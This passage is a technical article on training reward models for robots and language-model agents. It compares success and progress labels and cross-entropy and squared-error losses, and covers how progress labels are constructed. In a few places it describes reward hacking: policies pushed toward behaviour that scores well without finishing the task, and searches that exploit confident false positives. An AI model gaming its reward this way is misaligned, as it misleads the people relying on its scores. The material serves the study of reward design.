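# Progress scores or success labels: how the choice of target and loss shapes a reward model

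## Reward models and the labels they are trained on

A reward model is a neural network that scores all or part of an attempt at a task. Engineers use the scores to train or select a policy, the model or robot controller that carries out the task. A robot's policy turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. A language model working through a mathematics problem is also a policy. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) treats the problem and the steps written so far as the situation, and the next step as the action.

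Reward models come from reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries something, receives a number (the reward) and changes so that high-reward behaviour becomes more likely. More exactly, training searches for the policy with the largest expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and the discount factor γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. In a video game the reward can be the score, but a kitchen task has no built-in score, so roboticists have usually written a reward by hand for each task, for instance the distance between a bowl and a plate plus a test of whether the gripper has let go. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* that this effort grows with every task a general-purpose robot takes on. A reward model replaces the handwritten rule with one learned from examples. In *Reward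 Modeling*, a chapter of an online textbook, Lambert describes it as filling the role of the environment, which would otherwise supply the rewards.

To build a reward model, a team collects many attempts, good and bad, and labels each one. It then takes a network that already handles text or images and trains it to output a number close to the label, given the instruction and a record of the attempt. A loss function measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and training adjusts the network to reduce the loss. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) did this with about 45,000 pairs of robot video and score. Its training and test sets had different task descriptions, so the test measured how well the model could score tasks it had not seen.

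Almost everything then depends on what the label is.

### One attempt, several labels

Suppose a robot is told to put a cup in a drawer. It opens the drawer, grasps the cup, lifts it, and drops it on the counter beside the drawer.

The simplest label is a success label, which is 1 if the attempt met the goal and 0 if it did not. This attempt gets 0, and so does one in which the robot never moved.

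A progress label records how much of the task the robot completed, as a continuous number or as one of a few levels. Lee and colleagues grade the final scene on five levels. Level 1 means no change relevant to the goal, level 2 means a small but insufficient change, and level 3 means good progress with one or more major requirements unmet. Level 4 means a single minor requirement is unmet, and level 5 means every requirement is met. The cup attempt plausibly earns a 3, since the drawer is open and the cup is next to it but not inside. A stricter grader could defend a 2, because the cup is back on the counter and the final scene shows little evidence of the lift. A 3 represents 50 percent of the range rather than 60, because the scale starts at 1.

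A label's granularity is the number of distinct values it can take. The success label has two, this rubric has five, and a continuous progress label has no limit in principle.

One can also label the attempt step by step. Suppose the full job has five parts: open the drawer, grasp the cup, lift it, carry it over the drawer, and release it inside. The robot completed the first three, then dropped the cup. Here are three ways to label the four steps of this attempt.

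| What the robot did | Final outcome, copied to every step | Correct so far? | Share of the task done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened the drawer | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Grasped the cup | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Lifted the cup | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Dropped it beside the drawer | 0 | 0 | 0.2 or 0.6 |

The middle column of labels follows the rule that Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators for mathematics, under which every step before the first major mistake is correct and every step from that mistake on is incorrect. A step is a major mistake if it contains wrong information or if nobody could reach the right solution without undoing it. Dropping the cup meets the second condition because the robot would have to pick it up again.

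In the last column, the value after the drop depends on what the label measures. Progress falls back to 0.2 if the label describes the present state of the kitchen, because only the open drawer remains, but stays at 0.6 if the label records the most progress the robot has made. *ProgRM* (2025), which presents a reward model for agents that operate smartphone apps, uses a labelling rule that would give 0.6, because a step that matches no milestone takes the value of the last milestone before it. Neither choice is wrong, but reward models trained on the two versions would score every dropped cup differently.

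Progress is also easy to confuse with success probability, the chance that the task will succeed. Once the cup is in the air, 60 percent of the task is done, whichever robot is holding it. But the chance of success from that point might be 95 percent for a robot with a firm grip and 10 percent for one whose gripper slips. Success probability therefore depends on the policy that controls the robot from then on. Liang and colleagues place estimates of what a particular policy can still achieve and estimates of how far along a task is in different families.

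Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* that no single image can show progress, because progress depends on the goal and on what happened earlier. A photograph of an open drawer with a cup beside it could come from the end of the failed attempt, or from a kitchen where somebody left the drawer open and the robot has yet to do anything.

### What the scores are for

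Reward models have three main uses, and they put quite different demands on the scores.

In reinforcement learning, a reward model's score serves as the reward. Lee and colleagues trained a real robot arm this way, with their model scoring each episode from 1 to 5 when it ended. Before training, the arm pulled a drawer open in 10 percent of trials and moved a toy monkey onto a towel in 5 percent. After training, the rates were 80 and 50 percent. When a person supplied the reward instead, they were 90 and 75 percent. Each figure comes from 20 trials, so one trial changes it by five percentage points, but the gains are far too large for that to explain them. The experiment does not settle which kind of label is better, because the person gave a plain success reward and the model gave a graded one, so both the source of the reward and its granularity differed.

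Best-of-N selection uses a reward model without changing the policy. The policy produces N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) sampled 100 solutions to each school mathematics problem and returned the top-scoring one. Accuracy improved up to about 400 samples, then began to fall, which they attributed to the search finding wrong solutions that the reward model scored highly. Robots can use the same method to choose among candidate movements before making any of them.

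The third use is filtering data. Teams often train a policy to imitate recorded behaviour, and the recordings vary in quality. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward model to discard some robot demonstrations and reweight others before the robot learns from them. With language models, the recordings can be the model's own answers. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) describes, a team samples many answers and trains the model on those with high rewards. A filter that keeps only successes would discard the cup attempt, which includes a good example of how to open a drawer. Lowering the threshold to level 3 would keep that example, but it would also keep the drop.

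Whether one reward model is better than another depends on what the scores are used for. Best-of-N needs only the order of the scores within one set of candidates, so adding 10 to every score does not change the winner. A filter with a fixed threshold needs more, because a 3 has to mean roughly the same thing on every task. Reinforcement learning is the most demanding, because it keeps changing the policy to raise the score. If some behaviour scores well without accomplishing the task, training will lead to it (reward hacking). There is some evidence that these differences matter in practice. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test suite for the reward models of language models, reports that accuracy on its questions is a good guide to performance in best-of-N selection. For reinforcement learning, it found that high accuracy was necessary but not sufficient, because the details of the training set-up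 also mattered.

### Target, loss and unit

Anyone who trains a reward model makes at least three choices, and discussions of the subject often run them together.

1. The target is the quantity the score should estimate. It can be success, progress or success probability. It can also be a preference, which is a judgement that one attempt is better than another (this cup attempt beats one that only bumped the drawer, say).
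2. The loss is the formula that penalises the gap between output and label. Binary cross-entropy is the usual loss for yes/no classification, and mean squared error, the average squared gap between prediction and label, is the usual one for predicting a number. A third option is to have the network spread probability over ordered score ranges, or bins, and to train that binned output with cross-entropy.
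3. The unit is the thing that carries a label: the whole attempt, or each step or video frame.

The choice of target does not determine the loss. Cross-entropy is usually paired with yes/no labels and squared error with numbers, but published models have reversed both pairings. Cobbe and colleagues used mean squared error to train on solutions labeled right or wrong. They also tried cross-entropy and found a negligible difference. *ProgRM* uses binary cross-entropy with progress labels that can take any value between 0 and 1. The formula still works when a label is 0.6, but it does not turn that label into a chance of success. If the labels measure the share of the task done, so does the output, even though it passes through the same squashing function that classifiers use to produce probabilities.

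A single network can combine several targets and losses. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one robot reward model with three outputs. The first estimates progress for every video frame. Frame t of a successful demonstration that is T frames long gets the label t/T, and the network predicts it as a distribution over ten bins. The second estimates success for every frame with binary cross-entropy, where the label is 1 at the final frame and 0 at all earlier ones. The third predicts which of two videos shows the task done better, also as a binary classification. A frame two thirds of the way through a successful demonstration therefore has a progress label of about 0.67 and a success label of 0, and both are correct because they measure different things. Liang, Lin and colleagues write in their survey that "one loss serves several targets", and here the success and comparison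 outputs use the same type of loss for different targets.

An experiment is hard to interpret if it changes the target, the loss and the unit being labeled all at once. Suppose a team replaces a success classifier, trained with cross-entropy on whole attempts, with a progress model trained with squared error on every step, and the robot improves. The team cannot tell which of the three changes helped. The new model may simply have had more labels to learn from.

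### Outcome and process reward models

An outcome reward model learns from the final result of an attempt, while a process reward model scores each step.

Outcome and process reward models are less distinct in practice than their names suggest. The outcome model that Uesato and colleagues trained also produces a score after every step. It is called an outcome model because each step's label records whether the final answer is correct, as in the first column of labels in the table. Its score partway through a solution therefore estimates the chance that the solution will end correctly. Their process model is trained to predict whether the steps so far are correct, as in the second column. Lambert warns that authors have used "outcome reward model" in several senses, sometimes for any model that predicts whether an answer is right.

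The two names don't correspond to binary and graded labels either. The five-level score for robot videos is a graded label on a whole attempt, and "correct so far" is a binary label on a step.

Both kinds of model come from work on mathematics, where a computer could check a final answer but, at least in the early experiments, not the reasoning behind it. Cobbe and colleagues called their 2021 models verifiers and labelled each solution by its final answer alone, so a solution with bad reasoning counted as correct if its answer was right. Uesato and colleagues compared outcome and process labels in 2022, and Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, scaled process labels up to 800,000 human judgements of single steps. Later work has mostly tried to avoid human labelling. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes labelling each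 step by continuing the partial solution several times and counting how often it reaches the right answer. It also describes reward models that give partial credit for each subquestion.

### The choice a builder faces

Suppose a robotics team has ten thousand recordings like the one with the cup, most of them failures, and can label each one only once. With success labels, a robot that opened the drawer and lifted the cup gets the same 0 as a robot that never moved. Progress labels distinguish the two, but they also let a policy earn a middling reward by opening drawers and dropping cups. The team has to choose which label to collect and which loss to train with, and decide whether the same choices suit reinforcement learning, best-of-N selection and filtering.

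## What each loss learns and discards, in theory

In theory, the choice of label matters much more than the choice of loss. Given the same labels and unlimited data, binary cross-entropy and mean squared error train a model to give the same scores. But switching from success labels to progress labels can change which of two attempts scores higher.

### Both losses converge to the average label

Write y for the label and p for the model's score, both between 0 and 1. Wang, Kallus and Sun (2024), in *The Central Role of the Loss Function in Reinforcement Learning*, define the two losses for a single example as follows, where ln is the natural logarithm:

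- Squared error: (p − y)²
- Binary cross-entropy: −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

With a success label, only one term of the cross-entropy remains. It is −ln p for a success and −ln(1 − p) for a failure, where p is the model's score. For a failed attempt, raising the score from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the cross-entropy from 2.3 to 4.6, but raises the squared error only from 0.81 to 0.98.

Now fix the input, meaning everything the model sees, such as the instruction and the first ten seconds of video. The same input can come with different labels, because graders disagree or because the label records how the attempt ended and the video stops earlier. Let m be the average label for that input. The average squared error is then

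(p − m)² + the variance of the labels.

The model has no influence on the variance, so its best score is p = m.

For cross-entropy, the label y enters the formula only as a multiplier, so averaging over the labels just puts m where y was:

−m ln p − (1 − m) ln(1 − p).

The slope of this expression with respect to p is (p − m) / (p(1 − p)). It is negative when p is below m and positive when p is above it, so the minimum is again at p = m. This argument doesn't require y to be 0 or 1. Wang and colleagues prove the result for any distribution of labels between 0 and 1, and they show that a score at distance d from the average raises the cross-entropy at least 2d² above its minimum.

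Suppose an input's labels are 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 equally often, so their average is 0.6. The expected cross-entropy is 0.673 at a score of 0.6, compared with 0.693 at 0.5 and 0.696 at 0.7. The expected squared error is 0.107 at 0.6 and 0.117 at the other two scores. If every label were exactly 0.6, a perfect model would have a squared error of 0, but its cross-entropy would still be 0.673. A team that moves from success labels to progress labels may therefore see its cross-entropy curve level off well above zero even when nothing is wrong.

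The average score also equals the average label within groups of inputs. *Score Broadcast and Decorrelation* (Uzun, Erdogan and colleagues, 2026) proves that at the minimum of the cross-entropy, the error p − y is uncorrelated with any function of the input. So the two averages match across all the videos in which the drawer is open, all the videos in which the gripper is closed, or any other group defined by a feature of the model's input.

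Many other losses share this target. Following Savage (1971) and Gneiting (2011), *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) identifies them, under mild conditions, as the Bregman divergences. These include squared error and, after subtracting a term that does not depend on the score, cross-entropy. Absolute error, |p − y|, is not one of them because its minimum is at the median label. With success labels, it would give an input that leads to success 40 percent of the time a score of 0, the same as an input that never does.

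A reward model trained on success labels will therefore estimate the success rate under either of the two usual losses, and one trained on progress labels will estimate average progress. Cobbe and colleagues found a negligible difference between the two losses on mathematics problems, which fits this result, though the theory does not guarantee such a small difference with finite data.

### Where the losses differ

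The two losses reach the same place by different routes. A network usually computes its score by passing a raw number z through the sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts z, so the strength of each correction depends on the slope of the loss with respect to z. The sigmoid itself has slope p(1 − p), and the chain rule gives:

- Cross-entropy: (p − y) / (p(1 − p)) × p(1 − p) = p − y
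- Squared error: 2(p − y) × p(1 − p)

The factor of 2 only changes the step size, so dropping it leaves (p − y)p(1 − p) for squared error. The cancellation in the first line is not a coincidence. *Introduction to Machine Learning for the Sciences* (2021) also works in the opposite direction, deriving cross-entropy from the requirement that the gradient be proportional to the error.

The extra factor p(1 − p) is at most 0.25 and approaches 0 as p approaches 0 or 1. Here are the two gradients for a failed attempt, where y = 0.

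| Score given to the failure | Cross-entropy gradient | Squared-error gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.148 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0098 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0010 |

Under squared error, the correction for a failed attempt peaks at a score of two thirds, and beyond that it shrinks as the mistake gets worse. If the model scores a dropped cup at 0.99, cross-entropy corrects it about a hundred times as strongly. Squared error still has the right minimum, but training may stop long before the model reaches it. This matters for a reward model because best-of-N selection and reinforcement learning will find its confident false positives.

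The weakness comes from combining squared error with a sigmoid. With a linear output, the gradient of the squared error is again the prediction minus the label (up to the same constant), so a team that prefers squared error can avoid the problem by dropping the sigmoid. But the scores can then fall outside the range from 0 to 1.

Squared error's weak corrections are also an advantage when the label is wrong. Suppose a grader marks a clean success as a failure and the model scores it at 0.99. Cross-entropy pushes the score hard towards the wrong label, while squared error barely changes it. *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (2018) attributes cross-entropy's sensitivity partly to its having no upper limit. For a failure label and a score p, the loss is −ln(1 − p), which keeps growing as p approaches 1, whereas squared error never exceeds 1.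 *Making Sigmoid-MSE Great Again* (Tyagi, Rane et al., 2024) reports that squared error with a sigmoid matched cross-entropy on standard image datasets and did better on noisy data. However, those experiments also used an algorithm that adjusts the target outputs during training, so it is hard to say how much of the result is due to the loss.

### What success labels discard

Suppose attempts fall equally often into five levels of progress, and only the top level counts as success. One standard measure of how much a label can convey is its entropy, which is the average of −log₂(probability) over the values it can take. A graded label has five values with probability 0.2 each, so it carries log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits. The success label is 1 with probability 0.2 and 0 with probability 0.8, so it carries

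−0.2 log₂ 0.2 − 0.8 log₂ 0.8 = 0.72 bits.

A graded label carries an average of 1.6 bits more than a success label because it also records which of the four lower levels a failed attempt reached. This adds 2 bits per failure, and 80 percent of attempts fail. Over ten thousand recordings, the graded labels carry about 23,200 bits and the success labels about 7,200. When success is rarer, success labels carry even less, only 0.08 bits each if one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

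However, entropy counts distinctions whether or not they are useful. The camera's serial number, for example, would also carry many bits. A more informative measure is how precisely a particular quantity can be estimated from the labels.

Kipnis and Duchi (2019), in *Mean Estimation from One-Bit Measurements*, study the following problem. Each observation comes from a normal distribution with an unknown mean and a known spread, and the statistician learns only whether it fell above or below a threshold. How much worse is the resulting estimate of the mean? In large samples, the share of information that survives is

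φ(t)² / (Φ(t)(1 − Φ(t))),

where t is the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations, φ is the height of the normal curve at t, and Φ is the area below t. When the threshold sits exactly at the mean, φ² is 1/(2π) and the denominator is 1/4, so the share is 2/π, or about 64 percent. Ten thousand binary labels are then worth about 6,400 exact measurements. That is the best case. At two standard deviations from the mean the share is 13 percent, and ten thousand labels are worth about 1,300.

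Kipnis and Duchi also show that a statistician who can move the threshold after a first batch of data can get back to the 64 percent. Someone building a reward model usually can't move the threshold, because the task defines success. If the policy is weak, the threshold is far out in the tail of its results, where binary labels perform worst.

Suppose the five equally common levels come from cutting a normal variable into fifths. By the same method, a success label for the top fifth keeps 49 percent of the information about the mean, while the five-level label keeps 90 percent. A coarse rubric can therefore provide most of what a continuous measurement would. Medical statisticians have long given similar advice. *The cost of dichotomising continuous variables*, for example, recommends using several categories rather than two.

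Medicine also offers some evidence of how this works in practice. *The stupidity, the criminal vandalism, the wanton destruction of information* (Erik, 2026), a blog post about a paper Erik wrote with Stephen Senn and Frank Harrell, reports on 21,435 randomised trials, about two thirds of which had a binary outcome. Those trials had larger samples on average, but also larger standard errors and fewer statistically significant results. This suggests that researchers underestimate how much extra data a binary outcome needs. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the label, because trials with binary outcomes may differ from the others in many ways.

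Binary labels also have the highest variance of any labels between 0 and 1 with the same average. If a label y in this range has average m, then y² is never larger than y, so the average of y² is at most m and the variance is at most m − m² = m(1 − m). Li and Jun (2025), in *Second-Order Bounds for [0,1]-Valued Regression via Betting Loss*, point out that only labels that are always 0 or 1 reach this limit. With an average of 0.6, success labels have a variance of 0.24, while the earlier mixture of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 has a variance of 0.107. Estimating the average to the same precision would therefore take more than twice as many success labels.

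That last comparison is fair only when both kinds of label have the same average. They do when a team replaces a single success label with the fraction of several continuations that succeed, which reduces the noise without changing the target. Switching from success to progress changes the average, so the comparison does not apply.

### What average progress discards

Mathias, a reader of Erik's post, raised a case in which the binary label works better. Take two groups with a mean of 0, one with a standard deviation of 1 and the other with a standard deviation of 2. No amount of data will show a difference between their averages. But 31 percent of the first group and 40 percent of the second fall below −0.5, so a binary label with its threshold there easily distinguishes the groups.

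This problem is worse for reward models. For example, a robot that has to put a cup in a drawer might start with either of two moves, where each of the task's five parts counts equally.

- After move A, the robot completes the whole task half the time. The other half of the time it jams at once and achieves nothing.
- After move B, the robot always opens the drawer, picks up the cup and carries it over the drawer, but it never lets go.

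| | Average success label | Average progress label |
|---|---|---|
| Move A | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Move B | 0 | 0.8 |

A model trained on success labels learns that A is better, while one trained on progress labels, which record how far each attempt eventually got, learns that B is better. Collecting more data or switching between cross-entropy and squared error will not help, because both losses converge to the averages in the table. If the robot uses the progress model to choose its opening move, it will choose B every time and never put a cup in the drawer. Even if A succeeded 79 percent of the time instead of half the time, and otherwise achieved nothing, B would still have the higher average progress score.

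The general formula shows what has gone missing. Let s be the chance of success, and let r be the average progress of the attempts that fail. If only a completed task has a progress of 1, then

average progress = s + (1 − s)r.

For A, s is 0.5 and r is 0. For B, s is 0 and r is 0.8. The progress model learns only the combined number, which many pairs of s and r can produce. For example, an average final progress of 0.8 is compatible with any chance of success from 0 to 80 percent. A network that predicted a probability for each range of progress would distinguish A from B, although *Investigating the Histogram Loss in Regression* (Imani, Luedemann and colleagues, 2024) attributes the gains from such networks to easier optimisation rather than to the extra information.

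Success labels have the opposite problem. They give B the same score as a robot that never moves, even though a policy that behaves like B has only one more thing to learn. If every attempt in a dataset fails, all of them get the same label, and a model trained on those labels cannot learn which failures came closest to success.

One could object that the trouble with B comes from the number 0.8, and that is partly right. When a score is an average, the value given to partial success works as an exchange rate. Labeling B's outcome 0.8 makes ten near misses worth eight successes. A team that finds this absurd can label the same outcome 0.3, and A will come out ahead again. But then the label no longer measures the share of the task done, and the team has to defend a different exchange rate. (Preference labels only record which attempt is better, so they do not ask the labeler to state one.)

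### Why 0.8 progress is not an 80 percent chance

The progress labels so far have described where each attempt ended. Many reward models instead score the current moment, when progress is even less closely related to success. When the cup is hanging over the drawer, progress is 0.8 for any robot, but the chance of success depends on how reliably that particular robot releases the cup, and after move B that chance is 0.

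Suppose a task has five equally difficult parts and no mistake can undo earlier work. A robot that completes each part with 90 percent reliability has a 0.66, 0.73, 0.81 and 0.90 chance of finishing the task after one, two, three and four parts, respectively. At 50 percent reliability, the chances are 0.06, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.50. In both cases, progress scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 put the moments in the right order but are wrong as probabilities. That may be good enough for choosing among moments in one attempt. The order can be wrong when some parts are harder than others, because a robot that has done the easy 80 percent may be less likely to finish than one that did the hard part first.

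The same number can also be a probability. *From Static to Dynamic* (Ma, Qi and colleagues, 2025) labels each step of a mathematical solution with an estimate of how often continuations from it reach the right answer, and trains on these fractions with binary cross-entropy. A label of 0.8 means that about 80 percent of continuations succeed, whereas a model trained with the same loss on progress labels predicts the share of the task completed.

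Ma and colleagues keep the fractions instead of rounding them to 0 or 1 because they expect labels near 0.5 to produce weaker gradients and so matter less. The gradient p − y supports this only in part. With a label of 0.5, the gradient is at most 0.5 in size, and it is zero if the model already outputs 0.5. But if the model outputs 0.95, the gradient is 0.45 and training pushes the output down, because the loss treats the label as evidence of an even chance, not as a lack of evidence.

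In *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) object to such labels because success probability depends on the policy. They argue that whether a step is correct is a property of the reasoning, so it should not change with the model that writes the remaining steps. But a strong model can recover from a wrong step and a weak one can fail after a right one, so the chance of success is an unreliable proxy for correctness. Progress, like correctness, should not depend on which model writes the remaining steps.

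Success probability and progress also change differently during an attempt. Under a fixed policy, the chance of success now equals the average of the chances one step later, so it rises only when something goes better than expected and falls only when something goes worse. Progress, however, rises on every routine step. The success probability stays at 1 for a robot that never fails and at 0 for one that never succeeds, so in neither case does it show where in the task the robot is.

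The right target therefore depends on the use. For a single robot choosing between A and B, where a cup held over the drawer is worth nothing, it is the chance that this robot succeeds. If the task is to wash five dishes and each clean dish has equal value, the goal is average progress, and a robot that always washes four is better than one that washes all five half the time. Progress is also more natural for comparing demonstrations made by different robots, since a low chance of success might only reflect a clumsy gripper. Success probability also gives no guidance to a policy that has yet to succeed, so progress is more useful there. But if training continues with the same progress reward after the policy has learned to reach 0.8, the policy may stop improving at B.

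### The limits of these results

The claim that the loss hardly matters assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent the true averages, and correct labels, and no real project has all three.

With limited data, cross-entropy can have an advantage. Wang and colleagues analyse a learner that predicts the cost of each choice and picks the one with the lowest prediction. With squared error, the gap in cost between its choices and the best ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, so four times the data halves the gap. With cross-entropy, the gap can shrink in proportion to 1/n when the best choice has almost no cost, so four times the data cuts it to a quarter, and they prove that squared error cannot match this rate. Li and Jun derive a related guarantee for the accuracy of the predictions. Under cross-entropy, the main error term scales with the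 square root of the average of m(1 − m), where m is an input's chance of success. If every input has a 1 percent chance of success, the square root is about 0.1.

These results concern worst cases and idealised learners. The factor m(1 − m) is the variance of a success label with average m. Graded labels, such as progress scores, often vary much less, but the guarantee for cross-entropy does not improve when they do. Li and Jun propose a different loss, the betting loss, whose guarantee does depend on the actual variance, though they concede that it is still hard to compute. In reinforcement learning experiments with linear models, Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues (2025) find in *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* that algorithms using cross-entropy can beat those using squared error. This is at best suggestive for large neural networks, which are very different from linear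 models.

A model too simple to output the right average for every input must make errors somewhere, and the loss affects where. Suppose its score is too high by 0.05. Squared error adds a penalty of 0.0025 whatever the true average is, while cross-entropy adds 0.005 when the true average is 0.5 and 0.017 when it is 0.05. Such a model will therefore use more of its capacity on near-certain failures and successes if it is trained with cross-entropy. That is probably what a team wants if it is worried about false positives, but less so if it wants to distinguish progress of 0.5 from 0.6.

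Wrong labels change the target. If a grader flips each success label with probability η, the average label moves from m to η + (1 − 2η)m. With 10 percent of labels flipped, scores converge to 0.1 for hopeless attempts and 0.9 for certain successes, under both cross-entropy and squared error. The ranking stays the same as long as η is below one half, so the flips would not harm best-of-N selection in the long run, but they might harm a filter with a fixed threshold.

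*Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks* (Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry, 2017) proves that a loss resists this kind of error if its sum over all possible labels is the same whatever the model predicts. Absolute error meets this condition because, for a score p, the losses against labels 0 and 1 are p and 1 − p, which add up to 1. With two classes, the same predictions therefore minimize it under noisy and clean labels, for any flip rate below one half. But predicting the median minimizes absolute error, so this loss suits questions with a definite yes or no answer better than estimating a probability.

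Labeling errors that depend on the attempt do more damage than random flips. Suppose a grader sees the cup above the drawer and marks 30 percent of B's near misses as successes. The model converges to 0.3 for B and ranks it above an attempt that actually succeeds one time in four. Collecting more labels from the same grader doesn't correct the ranking, because those labels contain the same error.

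## Where progress labels come from and how they go wrong

Anyone who watches the cup attempt to the end can see whether the cup is in the drawer, but labeling the task 60 percent done requires choosing a scale first. Every method of making progress labels therefore assumes something about what counts as progress, and these assumptions fail in different situations.

### Simulators, clocks and stages

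Progress is easiest to label in a simulator, where a program can read the position of every object and compute a score. Lee and colleagues labelled attempts at three simulated tasks this way before they built their dataset of real videos. Such labels take almost no effort to produce and do not vary from grader to grader. (In formal puzzles, a planner can similarly count the steps that remain.) But they capture only what the program measures. If the score rises as the cup gets closer to the drawer, the robot can raise it by pressing the cup against the outside of the drawer. These measurements are also unavailable in a real kitchen.

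For real recordings, progress labels are usually based on elapsed time instead. Robometer's t/T labels, for example, need only the frame number and the length of the demonstration. They are accurate only if the robot makes progress at a constant rate and the recording stops when the task is done.

Elapsed time is not a reliable measure of progress, and recordings do not always stop when the task is finished. Chen and colleagues trained robots to fold T-shirts, where flattening the shirt can take a few movements or many. They report that a fully flattened shirt could get any label from 0.2 to 0.8. Human operators also often let the camera run after the robot has finished. For Robometer, Liang and colleagues checked ten recordings from each data source and set the end point by hand, which took about two minutes per source. In a few sources the end points varied so much that they did not use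 progress labels. One of these sources had 108,118 recordings, about a tenth of their data.

One remedy is to mark the stages of the task and use elapsed time only within each stage. Chen and colleagues had annotators mark where each subtask began and ended, then computed each subtask's average share of the running time across all demonstrations. A frame's label is the total share of the subtasks already finished, plus the current subtask's share multiplied by the fraction of that subtask's time that has passed. If flattening is the first subtask and takes 60 percent of an average run, a newly flattened shirt always gets 0.6. If a robot stalls halfway through flattening, the label still rises as time passes, but it can't exceed 0.6 during that stage.

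*Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also starts from stages that people have marked, but it samples the same number of frames from each stage, so every stage counts equally. Suppose a task has five stages and the robot spends half of a typical run on one of them, lining the cup up with the drawer. That stage is worth 0.5 if stages are weighted by their share of a typical run and 0.2 if they are weighted equally, and nothing in the video shows which value is right.

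### Milestones and recipes

A phone task is easier to divide into steps than a robot video, because the agent acts one tap at a time. Some test environments also report when the agent reaches a milestone, such as opening the right article. *ProgRM* uses these milestones and spaces the labels evenly between them, but few environments have them, and someone has to program them for each task. The paper also rules out counting successful continuations from each step, a common method in mathematics, because phone simulators are slow and often can't return to an earlier state.

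Its alternative is to identify the important steps by comparing successful runs. It uses the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of actions that appears in two runs in the same order, possibly with other actions in between.

1. Collect the successful runs for one task and put similar ones in the same group. The similarity of two runs is the length of their common subsequence divided by the length of the shorter run, and it has to exceed 0.6. Typed text can match partially, according to how close the meanings are, and two "do nothing" actions count as only 0.4 of a match.
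2. Extract the common subsequence of each group. This is the recipe. A task with two good strategies can have two recipes.
3. Take any run, successful or not, and find the recipe that it completes to the greatest extent. A step that matches position κ in a recipe of length L gets the label κ/L. Every other step keeps the label of the last match before it.

Suppose the task is to find an article on cleaning a kettle and bookmark it. An agent succeeds in ten steps, three of them useless. A second successful run takes eight steps, including one stray tap, and uses slightly different search words. The two runs share seven actions. If the search words count as a 0.8 match, the similarity is 6.8/8 = 0.85, so the runs belong to the same group and the recipe has seven steps.

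| Step | Action | Label from time, t/T | Label from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tap the search box | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| 2 | Type the search words | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 3 | Press search | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| 4 | Scroll down (useless) | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| 5 | Scroll back up (useless) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| 6 | Open the article | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| 7 | Do nothing (useless) | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| 8 | Open the menu | 0.80 | 0.71 |
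| 9 | Tap "bookmark" | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| 10 | Confirm | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The two columns never differ by more than 0.14, but that is enough to change the rewards substantially, because *ProgRM* uses the gain from one step to the next as the reward in reinforcement learning. Under time labels, every step gets a reward of 0.1, so 30 percent of the total reward goes to the three useless steps. Under recipe labels, those steps get nothing and the other seven get 0.14 each.

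The labels also differ when runs have different lengths. If another agent scrolls so much that it opens the article at step 16 of 20, the time label there is 0.8, while the recipe label remains 0.57. If an agent opens the article, scrolls four more times and gives up, the time label t/T for its last step is 1, but the recipe label is still 0.57.

The recipe method has its own weaknesses. It treats whatever successful runs have in common as progress. If both runs had scrolled down before opening the article, the recipe would have eight steps and the scroll would count as an eighth of the task. This is a real possibility when the same model produces all the runs, and the paper lists removing empty and scrolling actions as unfinished work. The method also needs at least one success per task, so the researchers wrote one by hand wherever their agents had none. The labels also can't fall during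 a run, so they never mark a step that undoes earlier work.

To test the recipe labels, the researchers trained one reward model on them and another on milestone labels, then compared both models' predictions with progress computed from the milestones. The average error was 0.126 for the recipe model and 0.036 for the milestone model. The comparison favored the milestone model, because it was trained on the same kind of label that defined the right answer, but an error of 0.126 is nearly a whole step in the kettle example.

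### Labelling the change instead of the state

Tan and colleagues label pairs of moments. Their model takes a "before" image and an "after" image and predicts how much closer the robot has come to the goal. Using the difference in progress as the label, which is the obvious choice, lets small errors add up. A model that overestimates each of 50 gains by 0.01 will score a finished task at 1.5 instead of 1.

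They therefore divide each change by the distance that was available. If progress goes from a to b, the label is

- (b − a) / (1 − a) when the robot moves forward, which is the share of the remaining distance that it covered;
- (b − a) / a when it moves backward, which is the share of its earlier progress that it lost.

In the cup task, lifting the cup raises progress from 0.4 to 0.6, so the label is 0.2/0.6 = 0.33. Releasing it in the drawer raises progress from 0.8 to 1, so the label is 0.2/0.2 = 1. Dropping it on the counter lowers progress from 0.6 to 0.2, so the label is −0.4/0.6 = −0.67. Since every label lies between −1 and 1, a running total built from the predictions always stays between 0 and 1. It can still drift within that range, so Tan and colleagues average it with two other estimates, one that compares the current image with the start and one with the goal.

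The drawback of dividing a gain by the remaining distance is that equal gains get unequal labels. A gain of 0.2 is labelled 0.2 at the start of the task and 1 when it completes the task. The division also doesn't correct a badly weighted stage, because the underlying scale is still built from marked stages.

### Rubrics

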